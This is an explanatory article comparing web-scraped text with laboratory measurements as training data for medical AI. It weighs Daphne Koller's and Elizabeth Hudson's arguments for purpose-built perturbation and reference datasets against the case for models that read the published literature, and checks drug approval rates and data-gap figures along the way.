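# Data provenance in medical AI: laboratory measurements of patients and web-scraped data in disease and drug modelling

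## Where medical training data come from, and how a medicine is developed

Medical AI uses trained models to diagnose disease, predict how patients will fare or help find medicines. These models learn from material people wrote, such as web pages, research papers and uploaded files, and from instrument measurements of patients, patients' samples or living cells. Researchers and companies disagree about which kind of data matters more for modelling disease and discovering drugs, and several prominent participants in the debate sell data or models.

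Someone who asks ChatGPT about dementia, for example, may get an answer from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI trained on a very broad mix of material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists text from Common Crawl, a free copy of a large part of the public web, along with reference works, scientific content and source code. Most of what the model learned about dementia therefore comes from what people have written about it, well or badly.

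Jacob Vogel and Lijun An, of Lund University in Sweden, developed ProtAIDe-Dx, a model that takes the levels of proteins in a blood sample and returns a probability for each of six conditions associated with dementia. They used data from 17,187 patients and controls with an average age of 70, according to *A deep joint-learning proteomics model for diagnosis of six conditions* (2026). Colleagues in an international consortium that pools protein data took part, according to Lund University's *New AI model can detect multiple cognitive brain diseases*. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking the AI-based diagnostic potential of plasma proteomics for neurodegenerative disease* (2025), reports a balanced accuracy of 69% to 96%, depending on the condition. Balanced accuracy averages the share of patients a test catches and the share of other people it clears, so a coin flip scores 50%.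 Lund University reports that Vogel still hopes to "inch closer" to a blood test that makes the diagnosis without other clinical instruments.

A chatbot trained on web pages will discuss any disease, but nobody can readily trace one of its statements about dementia back to the pages that shaped it. ProtAIDe-Dx does only one job, but each number it learned from comes from a particular person's blood sample, so in principle somebody can check it.

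### Provenance

The provenance of a dataset is the record of who or what produced it, when, where, how and why, and what anyone has done to it since. W3C, the web's standards body, similarly describes provenance in *PROV-Overview* (2013) as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which a reader can use to judge its quality or trustworthiness.

A complete record for a single protein level in a blood dataset would include the person's code, age, sex and diagnosis, the date and place of the blood draw, how long the sample was frozen, the instrument and procedure, and the laboratory that ran the test. It would also give the study's purpose and the terms of the volunteer's consent. It would list later processing steps, which are easily lost, such as correcting for differences between batches, removing odd values and merging the data with another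 study. The equivalent record for a web page would include the author, the date, the reason for writing, the author's sources, the day the crawler copied the page and the filters the page passed afterwards.

Drug regulators have begun to ask for records like these. *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drew up with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks developers to document "data source provenance", processing steps and analytical decisions in a traceable and verifiable way. The principles are a foundation for good practice, not detailed rules. Practice still falls short. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) counts traceability among four standards for scientific data, along with accuracy, completeness and timeliness, and has a section headed "Data Traceability Crisis".

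### Five sources

General web crawls are the least selective source. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs software that follows links from page to page, and it publishes the results to provide an open copy of the web. Nobody vets the pages for medical accuracy. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models now publish summaries of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for them. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, checked 39 of these summaries in August 2026 and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Outsiders therefore often learn little more than the name of a crawl, and some medical datasets circulating online have no known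 origin.

The written record is narrower, and people with some training wrote nearly all of it. The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, an index of biomedical abstracts and references, and PubMed Central, an archive of free full articles. Both exist to help doctors and scientists find one another's work, but they have also become standard training material. *BioBigBird* (Balaji, Kumar S and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical language model built at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and trained on about ten billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from PubMed abstracts and another ten billion from full articles.

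Curated databases hold experimental results in a fixed format. Scientists deposit the protein structures they determine by experiment in the Protein Data Bank, the central archive for such structures. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, was trained on these structures. ChEMBL, run by the European Bioinformatics Institute, records how strongly chemical compounds act on proteins and cells. Its curators take many of these values from published papers.

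Care records are produced in the course of treating patients. BioBigBird's third source of training data was MIMIC-III, a free database of de-identified records from more than 40,000 people treated in the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. A model trained on MIMIC-III learns about very sick people in one American hospital, treated according to the medical practice of more than a decade ago. Larger collections of more routine records are coming. UK Biobank's *Upcoming data* lists coded records from family doctors for its full cohort of half a million British volunteers, for release in 2027.

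For purpose-built datasets, researchers first decide what a model needs and then measure it. The clearest examples are perturbation data, which show how cells respond when a scientist switches off a gene or adds a drug. The figures here come from *Sources & Evidence*, Deep Phenotype's companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, who runs the drug-discovery company insitro and has a commercial interest in measured data. Xaira Therapeutics, another drug company, targeted every protein-coding gene in two human cell lines and measured gene activity in about 8 million cells. In 2026 it followed this with a dataset of 25.6 million cells in sixteen settings, and used the data to train its own model, X-Cell. Tahoe-100M, a drug dataset, covers more than 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines under roughly 1,100 treatments.

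UK Biobank's protein study is a borderline case in this category because it serves many researchers rather than a single model, but its procedure is also fixed in advance. *World's largest population proteomics study underway*, written by Dan N for UK Biobank's communications team, gives the full plan as up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples. About 100,000 of these are second samples taken from the same volunteers up to 15 years later, so researchers can track how protein levels change as people age and fall ill. Fourteen drug companies are funding the study. A pilot on 54,000 people came out in 2023, and UK Biobank says it led to research that found over 14,000 links between common genetic variants and altered protein levels. The first main release, covering 5,300 proteins for 150,000 people, is due in 2027.

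### A scale, not two boxes

Real datasets don't divide neatly into written and measured data, though the distinction is useful. Suppose a chemist uses an instrument to measure how tightly a compound binds to a protein, then reports the average of several runs in a paper. A curator copies the average into a database, and a health website later mentions that the compound "blocks" the protein. All four versions come from one experiment, but the paper leaves out the individual runs, the database also leaves out details of the method, and the website leaves out even the number.

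Some developers now deliberately convert measurements into text. *TheBioCollection* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), by a team centred on the company Trillion Labs, converts ChEMBL, the Protein Data Bank and more than twenty other resources into a training corpus of 52.6 billion tokens. One record may describe a protein's function, list the compounds that bind it and their measured binding strengths, and report how gene activity in a cell line changed in response. The records are written as sentences, but their key numbers came from instruments. The team also used software to calculate molecular properties and drew on structures predicted by AlphaFold, so some of the content was computed rather than measured. Each entry keeps its source identifier, so a reader can trace it to the original database.

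When Balaji and colleagues prepared journal articles to train their model, they kept only the introduction and conclusion of each one and deleted figures, tables and any line in which more than 70% of the characters were numbers. This is a reasonable way to get clean prose, but it means the model learned from millions of reports of experiments with most of the results removed.

Even ProtAIDe-Dx uses both measurements and recorded judgements. Its inputs are protein levels, but it also needed a diagnosis for each person to learn which protein pattern goes with which disease. A dataset's position on the scale depends on how many people handled each value and what information they left out.

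### Reliability and predictive validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is very reliable but wrong, and repeating the measurement will not reveal the error. A scale that gives a different answer each time is unreliable, even if its answers average out to the right weight.

Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts what will happen to patients. A scale that reads three kilos too high is nearly as useful as an accurate one for predicting which patients are likely to develop diabetes, because heavier patients still get higher readings. Even a perfect scale won't help much in predicting which of them will develop hay fever.

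Drug researchers meet the same problem with laboratory animals. Deep Phenotype cites a comparison of more than 100 genetic mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, in which the two most widely used reproduced only about 30% of the protein changes seen in human patients. Adding further features of the disease raised that to about 42%. A laboratory can measure such mice with great precision and still miss more than half of what goes on in a patient's brain. (The overlap in proteins isn't itself a forecast of whether a drug will work, but a low overlap is a reason to doubt forecasts from those mice.)

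### How a medicine is developed

Development starts with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug will act on. Developers have to judge whether changing that molecule would change the disease. Companies seldom choose untried targets. Deep Phenotype cites an analysis by L.E.K. Consulting in which about a quarter of the roughly 13,600 drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved 37 targets. The number of new targets entering development each year had fallen from around 100 before the pandemic to 30.

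The next step is to find a molecule that acts on the target and can reach it at a dose the body tolerates. Chemists screen large collections of compounds, or design new ones, and improve the best over many rounds. People who talk about AI "discovering" drugs often conflate this step with choosing the target. Roland (2026), who works for IQVIA, a company that sells data and trial services to drug companies, separates the two in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. The small firms he examined used AI most often to design a molecule, typically against a target that scientists already knew, and less often to find the target itself.

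Researchers then test the candidate in the laboratory and in animals to find out whether it is safe and promising enough to give to a person. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of early drug testing, lists the usual tools: cell lines, organoids (miniature tissues grown in a dish), chips that imitate organs, and animals.

Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I generally tests the drug's safety by giving rising doses to a small number of healthy volunteers. Phase II mainly tests whether the drug has an effect, and at what dose, in small groups of patients with the disease. Phase III tests it in many more patients, often against existing treatments. Deep Phenotype summarises a study of 640 new medicines that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008, of which 54% failed. Lack of efficacy accounted for 57% of those failures and safety for 17%.

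Finally, a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. Under the EMA's principles, the drug must have demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety, and its benefits must outweigh its risks.

In a widely used 2010 model of drug development, which Deep Phenotype reproduces, the last laboratory and animal work takes 12 months, Phase I takes 18, Phases II and III take 30 each, and the period from application to launch takes 18, for a total of nine years. Development times have since grown, and IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median for clinical development alone at ten years in 2025.

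### The odds of approval

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) puts the chance that a drug programme entering Phase I leads to approval at 13.8%. The estimate is based on records of more than 21,000 compounds from January 2000 to October 2015. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested in five diseases and approved for one counts as one success and four failures.

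Earlier studies estimated the success rate by multiplying together the shares of observed programmes that passed each phase. Wong and colleagues instead followed each programme from start to finish. Where a drug had records for Phases I and III but none for Phase II, they assumed that it had passed Phase II and that the record was missing. On the same data, the older method gives 6.9%, half their estimate.

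Norstella, whose Citeline business sells drug-trial data, gives a newer estimate of 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, using the older method, in *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, report another team's intermediate figure of 7.9% for 2011 to 2020.

| | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Estimate in Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2011–2020 | Norstella, 2014–2023 |
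|---|---|---|---|
| Passes Phase I | 66.4% | 52.0% | 47% |
| Passes Phase II | 58.3% | 28.9% | 28% |
| From Phase III to approval | 59.0% | about 52% | about 51% |
| Phase I to approval | 13.8% | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The phase success rates in the left-hand column don't multiply to the overall rate because Wong and colleagues treat unfinished programmes differently in the two calculations. They count a programme still waiting in Phase II as having passed Phase I, but leave it out of the overall rate because its final outcome isn't yet known.

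Part of the apparent halving of the odds across the bottom row comes from a change of method. Studies that multiply the success rates of each phase show a smaller decline, from 10.4% for 2003 to 2011 to 9.6% for 2006 to 2015, and then to the 7.9% and 6.7% in the table. Norstella attributes the decline to harder diseases, more crowded markets and companies abandoning weak drugs sooner. Abandoning a weak drug in Phase I lowers the success rate but saves the cost of a large trial, so a falling rate isn't entirely bad.

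Schuhmacher and colleagues, one of whom works at Novartis, found a success rate of 14.3% for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, ranging from 8.1% (AbbVie) to 22.8% (Amgen). Their standard is easier to meet because they count each active ingredient once and call it a success if the FDA approves it for any use. A low rate needn't mean poor business. AbbVie's drug Humira won approval for a dozen uses and brought in nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023, but this method gives a company no credit for extending an existing drug to further conditions.

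A fair range for the chance that one drug will be approved for one disease is roughly 7% to 14%, and this chance depends more on the disease than on the choice of method. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes reached approval, against 15.0% for disorders of the brain and nervous system and 33.4% for vaccines against infections. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* gives 8.5% overall and also reports the lowest rate for cancer, at 4.1%. A company that works mainly on cancer will therefore appear less successful than one that makes vaccines, however good the data behind its choices.

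## The case for measuring first

Between 86% and 93% of the drugs that enter human trials are never approved. In her August 2026 essay "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands", Daphne Koller argues that they fail mainly because developers don't understand the disease well enough to choose a good target. Koller taught computer science at Stanford for almost twenty years and founded insitro in 2018, according to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay. The essay was the first in Deep Phenotype, insitro's newsletter.

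Koller divides drug discovery into three tasks, as Shaywitz (2026) explains in *AI in Drug R&D*: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a molecule that acts on it, and testing that molecule in patients. AI has made most of its visible progress on the second. In Koller's image, companies are getting better at making keys, but often for the wrong locks. If the target doesn't drive the disease, faster molecule design only brings the failed trial forward. (David Shaywitz, who writes about drug research, once tried to persuade his employer to invest in insitro.)

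Elizabeth Hudson, who runs Ambitious Bio, a company that generates biological datasets for drug discovery, had made a similar case a few weeks earlier. *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem* (Hudson, 2026) argues that the field has worked backwards by choosing problems to suit the data that already exist. Hudson would start with what delays new medicines, which she takes to be finding targets, proving that they matter and testing drugs in people, and then collect the data those steps need.

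Neither of them numbers the steps, but the argument they share runs roughly like this:

1. Most drugs fail because their developers were wrong about the biology of the disease.
2. Scientists have never measured most of that biology.
3. No model can infer with confidence what nobody has measured.
4. So somebody has to produce the data on purpose.

Both women run companies that stand to gain if readers accept the last step, so the first three deserve a close look.

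### Why drugs fail

Lack of efficacy is the most common recorded reason for drug failure. It accounted for 57% of the failures among the 640 medicines that Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) followed in *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*. Deep Phenotype gives two counts for the late 2000s, in which lack of efficacy explained 51% of Phase II failures and 66% of Phase III failures. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, a review of heart cells grown for drug testing, reports a share of 52% for 2013 to 2015. These counts depend on companies stating their reasons, and companies gave none for 44 of the 218 failures in the 2013 to 2015 count.

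None of this shows that the companies chose the wrong target. Deep Phenotype describes three reasons a drug can fail to show efficacy. It may hit its target and change nothing, because the target has little to do with the disease. It may not reach the target in the diseased tissue at a dose patients can tolerate. Or the trial may be too small, use the wrong dose or enrol the wrong patients. Only the first reason directly supports Koller's claim, and nobody has worked out what share of failures each one explains.

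The second cause could account for many failures. Poor absorption and rapid breakdown in the body accounted for about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000, after companies began screening for these problems early. Efficacy didn't improve over the same period. In a 2022 review cited by Deep Phenotype, Sun and colleagues say they think some of the remaining efficacy failures are really delivery failures, in which a drug aimed at the right mechanism never builds up enough in the diseased tissue. They give case studies but don't count such failures, because developers rarely measure how much of a drug reaches the tissue.

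Faulty trials probably matter less. Of 114 trials that two British funders supported between 1994 and 2002, only 31% recruited as many patients as planned, but a company can usually redesign a trial that ran short and try again. Deep Phenotype goes further and attributes a badly chosen endpoint (the outcome by which a trial judges the drug) or a badly chosen group of patients to not understanding the disease. This is partly right, since a developer who knew the mechanism would have a better idea of whom to enrol. But by the same reasoning, almost any failed trial could be blamed on not understanding the disease.

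The usual counts may understate Koller's case in one respect. Hudson points out that a good target must drive the disease and must not be "load-bearing" in healthy tissue. If a drug damages the heart because its target is essential there, its developers were wrong about the biology, but the drug is counted as a safety failure.

Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled 36 datasets covering 1963 to 2016 and attributed 77% of failures to biological causes. This category includes lack of efficacy, side effects and poor absorption, so it is too broad to show how often the target was wrong. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and they read the figure as evidence that animal tests predict poorly.

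AstraZeneca's experience comes closer to a test. Of the candidate drugs it put forward between 2005 and 2010, 4% completed Phase III. The company then introduced the "5R framework", a set of checks that includes the evidence for the target, whether enough of the drug reaches it and which patients to treat. For 2012 to 2016 the rate was 19%, compared with an industry average of 6% quoted in PharmaTimes' *What goes up…*. Two AstraZeneca authors wrote in 2018 that projects now rarely failed on safety, and that the major remaining cause of failure was an incorrect scientific hypothesis.

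This is weaker evidence than the jump from 4% to 19% suggests. The company changed several things at once and had no comparison group, so the rise can't be credited to better targets alone. A drug typically takes more than seven years to get from nomination to the end of Phase III, so the 19%, measured over five years, has to combine different drugs at different stages. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) also objected that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, so they provide little evidence about the untried targets that Koller and Hudson want companies to pursue. The account of what still goes wrong is the company's own interpretation, since neither of its two published analyses breaks down the remaining failures.

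The pattern of failure across diseases may be better evidence. According to *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, failure rates are highest for drugs that act in a new way on an untried protein, and for diseases such as Alzheimer's whose causes scientists understand poorly. This fits the view that ignorance of disease is the main obstacle. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics also succeed more often than others.

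One of Koller's numbers doesn't match its source. Her essay puts the failure rate at more than 90%, and Deep Phenotype calls this well established and cites Wong and colleagues, whose 13.8% success rate implies that 86.2% fail. The claim itself is reasonable. Filipova and colleagues found an average failure rate of about 91% for the 2000s and 2010s, and the more recent industry estimates are higher still. (Their average has problems of its own, because many of the studies behind it draw on overlapping sets of drugs.)

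So the first premise holds in a weaker form. Lack of efficacy causes a little over half of late failures, and a poor choice of target probably accounts for the largest share of those, though the published figures are not enough to be certain.

### Five places to look for the missing data

A remaining objection is that the knowledge needed to choose better targets already exists in scattered places, and that a clever enough model could assemble it. Hudson responds by examining the places where people expect to find it.

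Hudson starts with scientific papers. The US National Institutes of Health spends nearly $48 billion a year on research, but most of what reaches the public is written articles. A laboratory analyses the data that bear on its hypothesis and publishes an account of them. She calls the result "a derivative of a derivative of a fraction of what was measured". Disappointing results are the least likely to be published, and the record of drug trials supports her argument. Journals published pivotal results for only 138 of the 344 failed drugs that Hwang and colleagues followed, and for only 6 of the 74 that companies dropped for commercial reasons. A model trained on journal articles therefore learns from a record in which drugs work far more often than they do in reality.

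Public databases are better, but they take years to plan and fill, and they tend to hold whatever is cheap to collect from large numbers of people. Researchers can read the genes of half a million volunteers much more easily than they can measure the proteins throughout their organs. A genetic study may link a gene to a disease, but it won't show whether the gene's protein is present in the diseased tissue, which cells make it or what else in the body depends on it. UK Biobank's large new protein study fills some of this gap, but it measures proteins in blood rather than in organs.

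Care records have the opposite problem. They follow people for decades, but they contain almost nothing for most years, then a burst of tests, prescriptions and complications when someone falls ill. Medicines stay on a patient's list long after the patient has stopped taking them. Some diagnoses reflect what the hospital needed to bill for. Hudson thinks such records are useful for studying care and outcomes, but they don't describe what a liver or a tumour is made of.

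Drug companies' private archives are the most promising of the five. Companies routinely interfere with a target and record what happens, which is the kind of data a model of disease would need, and Hudson grants that a model with access to it would learn faster. In her view, though, the archives lack baseline measurements of how much of a protein healthy people have in each tissue at each age, and how that varies. Contractors and older systems produced many of the archived measurements, and details of the instruments and procedures are often missing. Companies also tend not to run the same tissue through several machines to see whether the readings agree. Such work would help many drug programmes but belongs to none of them, so tasks with nearer deadlines take priority.

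Automated laboratories lower the cost of repeated work. They suit a few standard steps done at high volume, but biological research requires many unusual procedures on many kinds of sample. Perturbing one cell line in a thousand ways gives researchers a lot of information about that cell line but little about whether the results hold in other tissues or other people.

Hudson supports this overview with reasons but very few counts. Anyone can confirm that papers leave out most of the data, but it is harder to check whether the companies' archives would fall short, because no outsider has seen them all. Those archives also hold the kind of causal data that Koller says is scarce. Hudson opens with an estimate by Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, that people might know 10% to 15% of human biology. Ricks's wording makes clear that this is a guess, and it would be hard to make a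 better one without knowing how much biology there is.

### Counting what scientists have measured

Koller's companion document tries to calculate how many experiments would be needed. The human genome has roughly 19,400 genes that code for proteins, and Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of cells from 24 human tissues, distinguishes 475 types of cell. Switching off each gene, one at a time, in every type of cell would take about 9.2 million experiments, which Deep Phenotype rounds to 10 million. Switching off genes in pairs gives about 190 million combinations for each type of cell, or between 10 billion and 100 billion experiments in all.

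Scientists have tried about 10,000 perturbations in fewer than a hundred cellular settings, nearly all of them cell lines. Dividing 10 million by 10,000 gives a thousandfold shortfall, the figure in DeepTech深科技's headline. The table lists the main existing datasets. Its last column is the number of perturbations times the number of settings, which assumes that researchers tried every perturbation in every setting.

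| Dataset | Cells | What researchers did to them | Settings | Combinations tested, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replogle and colleagues, 2022 | 2.5 million | Switched off 9,866 genes | 2 cell lines | 20,000 |
| X-Atlas/Orion, 2025 | 8 million | Switched off every protein-coding gene | 2 cell lines | 39,000 |
| X-Atlas/Pisces, 2026 | 25.6 million | Switched off genes across the whole genome | 16, including stem cells | 310,000 |
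| Tahoe-100M, 2025 | Over 100 million | Added about 1,100 drug treatments | 50 cancer cell lines | 55,000 |

The last column suggests that the thousandfold figure is too high. Orion and Pisces alone, both from Xaira Therapeutics, cover up to 350,000 combinations of gene and cell. That is about 4% of 9.2 million, a shortfall of about 26-fold. The thousandfold figure is larger because it compares combinations of gene and cell with perturbations alone.

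The smaller shortfall is optimistic because it treats cell lines as if they were the cells in a person's body. A cell line is a population of cells, often from a tumour, that laboratories have kept growing, often for decades. The stem cells in Pisces are closer to ordinary tissue, but a young cell in a dish is still very different from a neuron in a 75-year-old. If only cells as they exist in people count, coverage is close to zero and the shortfall is far more than a thousand. The size of the gap therefore depends on how well cell lines represent patients' cells, which calculation alone can't determine.

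Deep Phenotype also expresses the gap in bytes, but this estimate looks much too high. It puts today's single-cell collections at 10 to 50 terabytes and a complete single-gene map at 10 to 100 petabytes, about a thousand times as much. Orion's 39,000 combinations fit into a 520-gigabyte download, or roughly 13 megabytes each. At that rate, 9.2 million combinations would take about 120 terabytes, roughly a hundredth of the low end of the paper's range. The discrepancy arises because the estimate treats today's 10 to 50 terabytes as the product of 10,000 perturbations, when most of that data describes undisturbed cells.

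The problem is still very large, because neither calculation includes the stage of a disease, the dose, the time since treatment or differences between people. Ten donors, three doses and three time points would multiply the 9.2 million by ninety, and no laboratory could test every pair of genes. According to Deep Phenotype, the conclusion would hold even if any of its figures were wrong by a factor of a hundred. That is true if pairs of genes are included, but not for single genes in cell lines.

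Researchers may not need the whole map. "We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines," Koller writes in a line that Shaywitz quotes, and she proposes narrower models for particular regions of biology. Anna Greka, a physician and scientist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, suggests another way to shrink the task in Greka (2026), *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*. She proposes looking for mechanisms that several diseases share and that a drug could act on, which she calls nodes. If many diseases converge on a few nodes, researchers could learn a lot from a small part of the map. The thousandfold gap is thus an argument against trying to build a model that covers everything, which Koller doesn't aim to do.

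### What AlphaFold had to learn from

Koller and Hudson both use AlphaFold as their example of what AI can do once the measurements exist. The Protein Data Bank, which supplied those measurements, holds about 200,000 structures, according to a speaker on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z. AlphaFold's public database now holds more than 214 million predictions. Hudson says the model "did not create the Protein Data Bank" but depended on it.

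The same numbers weaken the third premise. There are roughly a thousand predicted structures for every measured one, a gap about as wide as the one Koller finds in cell biology. Hudson says models "cannot infer, with confidence, the biology we have never measured". Taken literally, her claim is false, because AlphaFold predicted structures for 214 million proteins, the great majority of which nobody had measured. The claim should be limited to biology that follows different rules from the biology a model learned from.

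Folding meets that condition unusually well. A protein's shape depends mainly on physics, and evolution tends to preserve it long after the sequence has changed. Two proteins that share only 20% to 25% of their sequence routinely fold the same way. A structure from a bacterium can therefore help a model predict a human one, and scientists could pool measurements from every branch of life. This transfer applies only to shape, because a protein's function and interactions can differ a good deal between species.

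This also affects a second comparison that Deep Phenotype makes in bytes. It sets the 10 to 50 terabytes of single-cell data beside 1 to 2 terabytes for AlphaFold, and concludes that the smaller amount was enough to largely solve protein folding. But the 1 to 2 terabytes are the 214 million predictions, which are the model's output. The experimental structures that it learned from are about a thousandth as numerous. At the same size per structure they would fill one or two gigabytes. (Experimental files tend to be larger, so the true figure is probably higher, though not by enough to matter here.)

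The correction strengthens Koller's argument in one way, since it makes protein folding an even more extreme example of how much can be done with a small amount of well-chosen data. It also shows that file size is a poor guide to what a problem requires. If a few gigabytes were enough for folding, nobody can tell from file sizes alone whether cell biology needs terabytes or petabytes.

Koller uses Alzheimer's disease as an example of where data from mice and humans can't be pooled. Mice and humans share about 85% of their protein-coding genes, but immune and blood vessel genes differ more than most, and human genetics implicates both systems in Alzheimer's. Mice don't normally develop the clumps of amyloid protein found in patients' brains, because their version of the protein differs from the human one at three positions. They also process tau, the other protein central to the disease, differently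 as they mature. Giving mice human genes or mutations overcomes some of these differences, but the standard models still reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes in patients. With more of the same mice, researchers could measure those changes more precisely, but they wouldn't find the others.

Most disease biology lies between these two cases. Core metabolism, for example, works much the same way across mammals. For drug discovery, the important question is whether one type of human cell responds like another, and there are some early signs that it does. Xaira reports that its model, X-Cell, can predict how human T cells (a kind of immune cell) respond without having trained on them. If such results hold up, measuring a few dozen well-chosen settings might be enough to predict hundreds of others, much as a fraction of proteins was enough to predict the rest.

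Nobody can know in advance which parts of biology behave like protein folding. Finding out requires measuring at least some of the cases a model is meant to predict, so even an optimist about AI has a reason to pay for new measurements. This reason is weaker than the one Koller and Hudson give, because checking a sample takes far fewer measurements than filling the gaps in the data.

### Which data to make

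Koller and Hudson agree that somebody should produce the missing data, but they want different data. Koller puts most weight on perturbation. A drug is an intervention, so its developer needs to know what happens when something changes a gene or protein, and correlations don't show that. According to DeepTech深科技, she has described a target that insitro's AI ranked highly but that her team dropped after finding that the supporting data didn't establish cause. A blood test for dementia such as ProtAIDe-Dx can use a protein that rises in the blood of people with Alzheimer's whether it causes the disease or results from it, but the protein is useful as a drug target only if it is a cause.

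Hudson is more worried about the lack of a broad description of normal and diseased tissue. She wants laboratories to take the same sample and measure its gene activity, proteins, appearance and function, on both old and new instruments, and to treat animal and human tissue in comparable ways. She also wants every result to carry a complete provenance record, because without one a scientist can't tell why a protein is missing from a dataset. The tissue may not contain it, the instrument may have been unable to detect it, someone may have lost it while preparing the sample, or the reference database may not include that version of it. Hudson admits that nobody yet knows how many people and tissues such a reference would need, because the necessary estimates of natural variation don't exist, and she says that building it is partly meant to answer that question.

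Some large collections of measurements from human tissue already exist. The Human Cell Atlas, an international consortium, reported more than 100 million cells from over 10,000 donors in late 2024. CZ CELLxGENE Discover, which gathers human single-cell data from many laboratories, held 169.3 million cells in October 2024, of which 93.6 million remained after Deep Phenotype set aside duplicates. UK Biobank's protein study will add measurements from blood. All of these are observations of cells and people as they are, and do not show what would happen if a drug changed them.

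Each woman recommends roughly the kind of data her own company makes. insitro says it has accumulated more than 20 petabytes from automated experiments on cells, and Ambitious Bio generates reference datasets. Hudson thinks drug companies already hold plenty of causal data but lack descriptive background data, while Koller thinks descriptive data are comparatively plentiful and perturbation data are scarce. Both may be right about their own part of the problem. Experiments on cells can suggest that a target matters to a disease, but a company also needs to know where else in the body the target is active before giving anyone a drug.

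Neither kind of data shows what happens when researchers intervene in a whole, sick person. Clinical trials do, and each failed trial is an experiment on a human target that someone has already funded. Hwang and colleagues found that journals had published the pivotal results of well under half of failed trials. Some of the most useful missing data may therefore already exist, which counts against Hudson's claim that the missing map isn't hidden anywhere. Releasing the results of failed trials wouldn't supply her reference layer, but it would show which targets had already failed and in which patients.

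Koller's own plan is a loop. insitro looks for signals of disease in patients' genetics, medical images and molecular data, then uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb human cells and see which changes reverse the signs of disease. The results go back into the model, which helps to choose the next experiments. She argues that AI improves quickly where feedback is fast and cheap, as it is with computer code, which either runs or doesn't. In medicine, the final test is in patients and takes years. Even if an automated laboratory runs this loop very quickly, it can optimise for the wrong thing if its measurements in cells don't track what happens in people.

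insitro is a test of the whole argument, and the result isn't in. Drug companies have put money behind the approach: AstraZeneca agreed a $1.5 billion partnership with insitro, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development*, and DeepTech深科技 reports about $150 million in revenue from work with Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly and Gilead. But eight years after its founding, insitro's own candidates were only approaching their first human trials. Koller could have bought in a more advanced drug from another company, as other firms in her position have done. She chose not to, on the grounds that its success would prove nothing about insitro's way of finding targets.

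## The case for the written record

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two sets of medical papers. One set reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thicker blood. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help. Swanson proposed the idea from the published papers, without running an experiment. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients with the common form of the disease, but not in those whose Raynaud's came with another illness.

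Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". People who want AI to read the medical literature think there are many more of them. Koller and Hudson say somebody has to measure the biology that drug developers don't understand. The opposing view is that laboratories have already measured much of it and published the results in millions of papers, more than any one person could read. A model that can read all of them and reason across them could find treatments without waiting for new data.

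OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT to researchers, makes this case in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Biomedicine has split into more than 20 fields, each with its own journals and vocabulary, and each generation of scientists has to train for longer and specialise more narrowly. OpenAI borrows the philosopher Elijah Millgram's phrase "Great Endarkenment" for the point at which specialists can no longer judge the reasoning of specialists in neighbouring fields. A geneticist and an immunologist may then each hold half of an answer. A model trained on the literature of every field can translate between them.

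OpenAI also notes that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, after inflation, while DNA sequencing has improved a billion-fold. A shortage of measurements alone would hardly explain this. According to Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*, Stanford scientists built the AI research assistant Biomni after a similar observation that papers and data grow exponentially while discovery gets slower and more expensive. Koller fairly replies that sequencing records what is in people's genes, not what happens when a drug changes something. Still, the trend suggests that researchers are bad at using what they already have.

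OpenAI's examples don't support its argument very well. Its main example of AI removing a barrier between fields is AlphaFold, which learned from measured structures. Another example is Sid Sijbrandij, whose team used ChatGPT for coding and research when his rare bone cancer returned. The team also collected scans, monthly blood tests and single-cell gene activity data. Valius Sciences, the company that grew out of his case, found a possible treatment for one patient with brain cancer by measuring gene activity, after standard DNA testing had found nothing useful. ChatGPT helped people interpret the measurements in these cases, but the leads depended on the measurements.

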